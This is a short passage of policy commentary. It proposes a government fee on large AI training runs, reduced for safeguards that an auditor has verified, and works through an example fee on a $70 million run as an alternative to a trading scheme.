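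His argument about incentives doesn't need trading, though. A government could charge a fee on large training runs and reduce it for safeguards that an auditor has verified. With a fee of 10 percent, a company would owe $7 million on a $70 million run, or perhaps half that with good security and testing. The discount might be too large or too small, but it would still reward precautions worth taking, and one company's good behaviour wouldn't give another the right to take more risk.
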